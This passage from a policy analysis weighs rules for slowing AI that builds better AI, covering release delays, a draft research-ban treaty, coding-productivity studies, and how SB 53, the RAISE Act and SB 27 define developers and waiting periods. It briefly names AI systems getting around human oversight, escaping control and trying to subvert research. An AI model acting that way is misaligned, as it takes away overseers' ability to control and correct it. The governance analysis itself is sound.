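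Delaying release also gives outsiders less time to prepare. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months and immediately uses each one internally. If it releases each model after one month, the public is never more than one model behind. If a regulator makes it wait seven months, the public is two or three models behind, but the developer's research goes as fast as before. Safety researchers outside the company would study old models, voters and officials would have a poor idea of what AI could already do, and the company would have a growing advantage over everyone else.

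The essay acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces the near-term risk that people will use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Early release also gives other developers a better tool for their own AI research and lets them use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The essay treats this speed-up as perhaps the biggest drawback of early release, and mentions filters like Fable 5's as a way to reduce it. Delaying public release might also make it politically easier to delay internal use later. The essay still leans towards early release, though without much confidence.

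The argument is convincing if the aim is to slow the feedback loop, because that loop depends on the developer's internal use of its models, and a limit on public access slows only the developer's rivals and customers. Delaying public access makes more sense if the danger is misuse by customers, as the government believed in June. The author would have companies release any model close to fully automating AI research before using it for their own research, and a waiting period encourages that order.

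### A treaty against dangerous AI research

The strictest general restriction would apply to AI research itself, whether or not the researchers used AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would do this. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. The treaty would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

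The treaty would first limit the size of training runs. It would ban any run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of SB 27's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce this, governments would put every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a hobbyist or small laboratory could hardly exceed it by accident.

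A limit on training size becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in four years, and a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. Sudden advances would weaken the limit further. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

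Article VIII of the draft therefore also restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international body would class each activity as Controlled or Banned. Each government would monitor controlled research and would have to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", including universities and lone programmers. The treaty would also forbid countries to fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

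Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also cite a precedent, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default even when private citizens produced it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

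The authors concede that the treaty has no political support yet, and that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They judge these drawbacks acceptable because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A reader who puts the risk far lower has little reason to accept a research ban that may last for decades.

The draft would let the bank's programmers keep their coding agent, because it allows people to keep using existing models. But the draft dates from 2025, when its authors thought it was not obvious that existing AI could do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as how developers train it. The success rates that OpenAI reported for its research agents in October 2026 show that AI is getting closer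 to that point. A treaty written now might have to monitor what people ask coding agents to do, which would produce the same kind of false alarms as Fable 5's filter.

### What a ban on AI coding would cost

The broadest restriction would ban everyone from using AI to write software. The draft treaty stops well short of this, but estimating the losses from such a ban shows what other people avoid losing when a rule applies only to frontier AI developers.

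*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same that month. Its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

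This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods miss part of a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so other firms may well gain less.

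In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use).

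If AI multiplies output by *m*, taking it away reduces output by 1 − 1/*m*. Applied to the two studies, this gives a rough idea of what users of AI coding tools would lose:

| Measure | Study | Output with AI, compared with none | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Demirer and colleagues | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests at one company | He and colleagues | 1.46 times | 32% |
| Projects worked on | Demirer and colleagues | 1.5 times | 33% |
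| Releases | Demirer and colleagues | 1.3 times | 23% |

The loss is smaller at stages closer to the finished product because people still have to review, combine and release the code. Demirer and colleagues estimate that human effort and AI output are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In their type of model, if the two inputs have equal weight, a stage's output is (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *c* is the code that reaches it and *h* is human effort. Starting from *c* = *h* = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

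A ban might reduce the useful output of developers who use AI by between a quarter and a third, judging by releases and pull requests. Consumers might notice a smaller effect, because Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in several of the four marketplaces they examined but no increase in total use of new apps. Their data, however, leave out most software that companies write for themselves, such as a bank's payment system. Coding agents have also improved since the studies ended, so the loss could now be larger.

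Going back to coding without AI would also cause problems. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, and the share that any human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality had not obviously suffered. But after a ban, people would have to maintain a lot of code that AI had written and that some of them had never read.

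Restricting everyone's use of AI would delay frontier AI very little beyond what a developer-only rule would achieve. Anthropic estimates that only about 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic concerned frontier model development. That figure excludes use by the company's own staff, which a developer-only rule would cover directly. Banning AI coding for everyone would also slow frontier developers, but mostly by stopping their own use of it, as a ban at those companies alone would.

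### Small, foreign and future developers

Some general restrictions can reach developers that a rule limited to frontier developers would miss. SB 27, for instance, would cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. That may include every developer that matters today, but training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need about 120 after four years. At the fastest, it would need about three after two years. A company too small for any spending threshold to cover could then train it.

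Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. If a model can automate AI research and its weights become public, a group with a few chips could use it to look for better training methods. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A rule on American companies would not cover them there, but a treaty would if their new country had joined.

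Foreign developers matter sooner. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American developer-only rule can't bind that company. Anthropic's filter applies to its customers abroad, but they can switch to an unfiltered model, and export controls can't take away a model that a foreign company has already trained. Of the general restrictions described here, only a research ban that most countries enforce would hold back small, foreign and future developers. Governments would have to track thousands of researchers and groups of as few as 17 AI chips, whereas a developer-only rule requires them to inspect a handful of companies.

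## Which companies, models and work a rule would cover

A developer-only rule has to specify which companies it covers, which models it restricts and what work people may not do with those models. Inspecting a handful of companies is simple only if the law makes clear which companies they are. Lawmakers have some practice defining the companies, because California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but they have much less practice defining the models and the work.

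### Choosing the companies

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the figure in SB 27 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

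New York's RAISE Act originally required the same 10²⁶ operations but also a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. It defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power. In 2026 the state replaced that spending test with California's revenue threshold, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text published by the New York State Senate no longer has a distillation clause.

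A test based on computing power can miss a strong model trained with little of it. Suppose one company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a second company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on the large one's answers. The small model may be nearly as good, but the second company wouldn't count as a frontier developer. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests counting the large model's computing power towards the small one's total. Regulators would then need both figures, which companies don't always disclose.

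A revenue test can cover a rich company that is far from the frontier. Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it would arguably have to count the computing power that Alibaba used, which could make it a large frontier developer. Airbnb might not know whether it was one, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed the figure. The test would also miss a start-up that had billions from investors but no product, and so no revenue, however good its model was.

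In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank whose programmers use a coding agent is clearly not covered. Airbnb's status is unclear because fine-tuning changes the model itself. A company wrongly classified as a frontier developer would have to do some paperwork under a disclosure law, but under a developer-only rule, Airbnb's engineers could lose access to the newest AI for work on their customer-service model. A developer-only rule therefore needs a more accurate definition.

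SB 27 sets a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on frontier AI research. This would presumably leave Airbnb out, but spending doesn't measure how advanced a company's models are. A company that spent $2 billion and was still a year behind its rivals would face the limits, while one that reached the frontier for $300 million would not. Someone also has to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier AI research, so which companies are covered depends on how that work is defined. SB 27 also has a test of training size, but almost any company that spends $1 billion on frontier research will meet it.

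Measured capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but the result depends on the measure. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has never seen. To calculate it, a tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, and perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and a model that predicted the text better would have a lower perplexity.

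Developers usually measure loss after the first stage of training, and much of a model's ability now comes later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A test based on perplexity would treat the two models as equals. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and the difficulty of comparing figures between companies. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text poorly.

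A broader set of tests would separate GPT-4o from o3. But a company gets its score only after training the model, so it can't be sure in advance whether the rule will apply. A start-up that slightly improved the best open model might also score near the frontier without being able to train such a model itself.

### How a threshold drifts from its purpose

Computing power, revenue and spending are proxies, or easily measured stand-ins for what matters. A threshold that fits well when lawmakers choose it may fit badly a few years later. Because training a model of a given ability takes less and less computing power, an efficient developer could match the frontier models of 2025 within a few years while staying well below SB 53's threshold.

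At the same time, the threshold would cover more companies. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models will exceed 10²⁶ operations as chips improve and investment grows. Some of those models will be far behind the best. The law would therefore miss some capable developers and include some weak ones, even if nobody tried to evade it.

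California's lawmakers expected this and required the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computing power and revenue meet these criteria better than capability does, although capability fits the purpose better. The department can only make recommendations, which the legislature would have to act on.

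A developer-only rule could start with SB 27's spending test and let a regulator add any company whose own models score near the frontier. Curl similarly proposes that SB 53 count all the computing power behind a model but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. Either approach would leave out Airbnb. Letting the regulator add companies would also cover the developer that reached the frontier for $300 million, but it would create some uncertainty for companies near the cutoff.

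### When a model counts as new

A waiting period needs a date when training ended, and companies often don't have one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only by staff has no release schedule, so its developer can keep fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools and making variants for different teams. Staff may also start using a model before it is finished. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of giving its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, with "increasingly broad uptake".

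Anthropic's promise doesn't mention snapshots. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), quotes the company as promising to wait 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Read literally, this would let researchers use a nearly finished model and make them stop only for the two weeks after training ended. Anthropic may well intend to include snapshots, but a law would have to cover them explicitly and specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier.

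SB 27 avoids both problems by starting the waiting period at the last change to the model's weights. Suppose the wait is 60 days and a developer finishes a model on 1 January 2027. Its researchers can use that version from 2 March, as long as the developer keeps an unchanged copy. If the developer also makes a version with adjusted weights on 20 February, that version has to wait until 21 April. A company that updates its model every week would do its research with a copy about two months old, and an inspector could check this by comparing files.

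One drawback is that a safety fix also restarts the waiting period. If the January version had a dangerous fault, researchers would be allowed to use the faulty version but not the corrected one. The bill could exempt small safety fixes, but someone would have to decide which fixes counted as small.

Under SB 27, the clock also would not restart when a model improves through better tools or more computing power to work through each problem, because its weights stay the same. Kwon and Casper explain that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats both as possible reasons to update a model's safety report.

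Amodei's proposed law would restrict only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the restriction by improving its model in small steps. Suppose a model's score rises by one point a week and a significant improvement is five points. No weekly version is significantly better than the last, so the waiting period never begins. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a version of the rule that would solve this by letting researchers use any model that is no more capable than the ones the company had trained a set time earlier. With a 60-day wait, the newest version in this example would score eight or nine points above the limit. This approach would also let researchers immediately use a new model that is cheaper but no better, though it requires a reliable measure of capability. Starting the wait from the date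 the weights last changed would be cruder but much easier to verify.

### Seven hard cases

The definition of the work matters most to the people who have to follow the rule. The table compares two rules in seven cases where someone uses a model that a frontier developer finished last week. Under SB 27's waiting period, the developer can't yet use the model or its output to build better models. A general restriction would forbid everyone, including the developer, to use the model for AI research.

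| Use of the new model | Would the developer-only rule stop it? | Would the general restriction stop it? | Should a rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the developer fixes a billing page | No | No | No |
| The model speeds up the cluster it runs on | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the gain reaches research |
| The model grades training data for the next model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model does safety research that also improves capabilities | Partly | Unclear | Allow the research but delay using the result in training |
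| A chip company's engineer designs an AI chip | No | Yes, if chips count as AI research | No |
| A university group finds a better training method | No | Yes | No |
| A start-up adapts an open model | No | Yes | Not unless the result is near the frontier |

Using AI to fix the billing page is ordinary coding, and a rule that blocked it by mistake would have almost no effect on AI progress. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the classification of work hardly matters if the work uses little computing power. The mistake would still matter to the engineer, who would have to fix the page with an older model.

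Work on a computing cluster is harder to classify because it can help both customers and research. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 optimised the cluster it runs on and raised token generation, the rate at which the model produces text, by over 20%. Customers get faster or cheaper answers, but research agents and reinforcement learning also depend on generating text, so the same chips could do more research. If a compute floor left 5% of a company's chips for research, a 20% gain would let those chips produce as much text as 6% did before.

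People who have tried to define research automation disagree about work on the software that runs a developer's computing cluster. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's list of "mundane and unremarkable activities" for which companies have long used AI, including making the calculations on their chips more efficient. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes maintaining core infrastructure in its list of "privileged tasks", which materially shape how a developer builds AI. That list is for disclosure, so it can be broad. A waiting period should let the developer use faster software to serve customers immediately, but use it for research only after the wait ends.

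Grading training data is a clearer case, because the grades are the model's output and affect what the next model learns. But Amodei counts writing code to filter data as a mundane activity. Whether a model writes a program to remove bad text or reads the text and removes the bad parts itself, the next model may end up with much the same training data. SB 27 treats the two methods alike, because its wording depends on whether the output materially improves training. That is sensible, since better data is one of the most direct ways for one model to improve the next.

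The developer-only rule and the general restriction differ most in their effect on people outside frontier developers. The developer-only rule does not restrict engineers at a chip company, for example. Designing AI chips does advance AI, and Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 and the draft treaty both treated it that way. But a new chip takes years to reach data centres, so making its designer wait 60 days for a better model would achieve little. Some frontier developers, such as Google, design their own chips, and SB 27 would need to specify whether that counts as frontier AI research.

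The university group may have found an important method, but it lacks the chips to use it at full scale. The method affects the frontier when a frontier developer adopts it. On a literal reading, SB 27 might already cover that adoption. If the method came from the developer's new model, the developer couldn't use it in training until the wait ended, but the academics could publish it immediately. New York's law exempts accredited universities in the state for academic AI research. A general restriction could include a similar exemption, though an independent research group might not qualify.

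A start-up might fine-tune an open model to draft contracts and use the new model to write the training code. This is technically AI research, so the general restriction would stop it, but the developer-only rule would not, because the start-up spends far less than $1 billion. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build on open models and offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. If a company did this, its model's score would be a better reason to restrict it than its fine-tuning of models.

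### Safety research that makes models more capable

Suppose a team uses the new model to find a fix for AI agents that ignore their instructions, which would improve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic's promise would allow this project because it covers research by its purpose, specifically research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". SB 27 depends partly on the effect: it lets a developer run the new model for safety, but forbids using the output to materially improve the training of frontier models. The team could do the research, but might have to wait before using the fix in the next model.

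A company knows a project's purpose from the start, but outsiders have to trust what it tells them, and they can measure the project's effect only after the work is done. Westover and Sheffield want categories that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that would still slow progress if companies reframed their work to fit them. They don't try to predict which projects will improve capabilities, because they think the boundary is too fuzzy. The simplest definition that meets their conditions counts everything an AI company does as capabilities research. They would exclude some safety work and some product development, but would drop those exclusions if they proved too hard to apply.

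They also prefer a rule that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because wrongly treating a safety project as capabilities research harms that project, while wrongly exempting a capabilities project stops the rule from working. How much a safety project suffers depends on the type of rule. Under a waiting period, the team can keep using an older model and get the new one a few weeks later, whereas a limit on computing power forces it to compete with capabilities teams for a small share of the chips for as long as the limit lasts. A short waiting period can therefore use a broad definition with less harm to safety work. It could exempt a few activities that are easy to recognise, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and monitoring agents.

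### What existing law says about internal use

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use, but neither limits how long or how much a developer may use a new model in its own research. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they require a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so a developer can use an unreleased model for months without publishing a report. Pistillo gives the early example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before releasing it.

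Large frontier developers have some duties before they release a model. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another agreed schedule. New York also requires them to file a disclosure statement, and to renew it at least every two years, so that the state knows which companies it oversees.

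These duties concern accidents and misuse rather than the speed of research. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer whose research suddenly went five times faster would have nothing to report unless it also saw a risk of such an incident.

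The laws also require companies to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company uses its own criteria to decide whether it has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Regulators receive summaries and have no independent way to check them.

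According to Pistillo, it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use". But it exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A frontier developer could argue that its research agents fall under one of these exemptions. Kwon and Casper think the exemptions are narrower. In their view, speeding up the development of commercial models isn't purely scientific research, and the second exemption ends once staff start to rely on a system.

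The EU's code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues explain that it also requires reports on a model to describe how the model is used to develop other models. But Kwon and Casper point out that a detailed report is due only when the company puts the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures.

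### Measuring automation instead of defining it

Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement as something a company either does or doesn't do. A rule could instead become stricter as a company automated more of its research. For example, a company might have to wait 14 days if AI completed less than a quarter of its research with only high-level supervision, 60 days if AI completed between a quarter and a half, and nine months if it completed more than half. Anthropic's figure for August 2026 was 26%, so it would have narrowly qualified for the 60-day wait.

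Such a rule needs a measure that outsiders can trust. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14, several of which could help to decide how strict a rule should be:

- how a company divides its computing power between activities, including running AI agents internally;
- computing costs as a share of all research spending;
- how researchers divide their time, including how much of it they spend checking AI's work;
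- how far the company uses AI in major decisions, such as which model to train next;
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

None of these measures is enough alone. If a company spends $3 billion on computing power and $1 billion on researchers, computing makes up 75% of that spending. If its computing bill triples and its staff costs stay the same, the share rises to 90%. That could mean that AI agents have taken over much of the research, or only that the company trained a larger model. Figures on researchers' time would help distinguish the two, but tracking time takes more effort and raises privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

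The use of computing power is the easiest of these to turn into a limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job, including its chip time and type of work. Companies would regularly publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. A regulator could adjust such a limit gradually, but someone would still have to label each job, so cases like the cluster and the safety project would remain hard to classify.

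Chan and colleagues recommend that governments start by building confidential reporting systems. They suggest collecting data on computing power, spending, AI's role in major decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. Companies could supply the spending figures fairly easily from records they already keep. The incident data would take longer, because companies first have to agree on what counts as subversion and build systems to detect it. A regulator with a year or two of this data could set the bands of a graded rule much better than one choosing them now.

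## Whether it is fair to restrict only frontier developers

A rule that restricts only frontier developers could be unfair even if it precisely defines the companies, models and work it covers. An engineer at a frontier developer and a programmer at a bank may ask the same agent why a batch of jobs keeps crashing, but the rule might require only the engineer to use an older model. Supporters give three reasons for treating them differently: only a few companies can complete the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, those companies create the risk and can reduce it most easily, and a general restriction would burden millions of people who add almost nothing to the danger.

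### Why the duty would fall on a few companies

Completing the loop takes a great deal of computing power and staff who know how to train frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten American firms that build them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, the acceleration comes from inside these firms.

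Outsiders such as universities and chip companies also contribute to frontier research, but their work speeds it up only when a frontier developer uses it. The claim that only a few companies matter could become false as training gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule on large companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own.

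The argument about cost has a parallel in accident law, which often places liability on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Unlike its customers, a frontier developer knows when it finished a model, which of its staff use it and what they use it for. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can rarely detect dangerous traits that a model acquired in training. A waiting period burdens the developer by slowing its research, but rules aimed at anyone else would have to restrict far more people to slow the loop.

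A rule on users can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

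Anthropic estimated that 0.03% of Fable 5's traffic concerned frontier model development, or about 300 requests in every million. Suppose a filter enforcing a general restriction caught all 300 but also flagged 1% of the rest by mistake. It would stop almost 10,000 harmless requests, 97% of everything it stopped. A developer-only rule would stop none of those 10,000. The 1% error rate is only an illustration, but even an accurate filter would mostly stop harmless requests when its target is this rare.

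### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish three ways to regulate AI. Use-based rules restrict what people do with it. Model-based rules cover any model that crosses a threshold, such as an amount of training computation. Entity-based rules cover a company's activities as a whole once the company crosses a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based rules for frontier AI, and their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. SB 27 uses the same sum.

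Their main reason is that companies change more slowly than models do. A threshold based on training computation can miss strong models, and automated AI research makes such a threshold even harder to apply. For example, a developer's largest model might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model that falls below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to treat the new model like the old one, and whether the answer changes if people contributed half of the discovery. They would not have to decide this if the rule were based on the company's spending.

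Some risks also extend beyond any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or might use a model with unintended goals to update its other models and monitor the company's security. A rule that covers the whole company can address these risks.

However, the entity-based argument is about whom to regulate, so a rule that imposes a waiting period would still have to define when a model is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the companies should have to do, and describe a range from disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants receive. Ball later opposed binding safety standards for frontier developers. His Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, argues that officials could not yet design good standards and might make safety worse. He preferred to have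 private organisations check whether companies kept their own promises. The entity-based argument is therefore a good reason to aim a rule at frontier developers if lawmakers have already decided to limit AI research, but it does not show that lawmakers should limit it.

### The precedent of the largest banks

A small-town bank and JPMorgan Chase can offer the same mortgage on the same terms, but JPMorgan has to follow much stricter rules. Deposit insurance can usually contain the damage if the small bank fails, but if JPMorgan failed, people who had never dealt with it could lose their jobs. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to pass tests of whether they could survive a severe recession, and they had to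 plan for their own orderly failure. The few banks whose collapse could endanger the whole financial system must also hold extra capital to absorb losses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. They think this is why American law often regulates banks as companies and drugs as products. A frontier developer is more like a bank, because it constantly retrains its models and gives them new tools, which can quickly change how dangerous they are.

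The banking threshold also shows that firms below a cutoff can pose serious risks. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed its own lighter treatment of banks that size. An AI company that spends slightly less than $1 billion could likewise matter more than lawmakers assumed.

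The comparison with banks is weaker in three respects. Even the smallest bank has to follow basic banking rules, while a rule for frontier developers alone places no limits on smaller AI companies. The stricter rules help large banks survive losses but don't require them to develop new products more slowly. Congress had also already seen the harm when it passed Dodd-Frank. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting AI, that the law passed only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. They argue that lawmakers must not wait for a catastrophe with AI. The banking rules show that size can justify stricter duties, but whether it can justify a duty to slow down depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

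### Like cases and different effects

The law should treat like cases alike, and the bank programmer's request looks very much like the engineer's, but the combined effect of such requests differs between their companies. One repair to a training job may save only a few hours, but thousands of these repairs at a frontier developer all contribute to the same few models, while repairs at banks contribute to none of them. It therefore makes sense for a rule to apply to the company and not to each person who uses an agent.

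SB 27 would also let the developer's engineers use a new model for ordinary coding, which makes it fairer than a company-wide ban on new coding agents.

A company just above the threshold has a better complaint. Suppose one company spends $1.1 billion a year on frontier research and another spends $900 million, and both are working on the same training method. There is no moral difference between them, but only the first has to observe the waiting period. Any numerical threshold creates cases like this. Lawmakers could reduce the disparity by starting with a short wait and lengthening it as spending rises, perhaps 14 days above $1 billion and 60 days above $5 billion.

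A single sharp threshold may also discourage growth. A company that raised its spending from $950 million to $1.05 billion would bring all its frontier research under the waiting period, so it might stop at $999 million. Discouraging companies from spending more on frontier research is close to the rule's purpose, though the same effect would be a serious defect in most industries.

The rule punishes success less than it may seem to. SB 27 applies based on how much a company spends on frontier research, so a company can have huge profits or the most popular chatbot without coming under the rule. Howard's proposal, which restricts only the company with the top-ranked model, penalizes success much more clearly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a high spending threshold spares start-ups, so the regulation does less to concentrate the market.

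### Whether the rule would help the companies it restricts

Critics of the companies' proposals have predicted opposite effects. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He wrote that requirements like these are fixed costs that a large developer with one family of models can absorb, but that they don't work for the many small custom models businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). President Trump, however, had said in September that strong regulation would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The same rule couldn't both protect the largest companies from competition and bankrupt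 them.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose complying with a law costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of research spending for a company that spends $10 billion, 2% for one that spends $1 billion and 40% for a start-up that spends $50 million. If the law covered everyone, it would give the largest companies a big advantage. But under SB 27's threshold, the start-up would pay nothing, and neither would a business that adapts a small model for its own use. The companies with most reason to complain would be those that had only just passed $1 billion, since compliance would take up ten times as large a share of their research spending as it would for a company that spends $10 billion.

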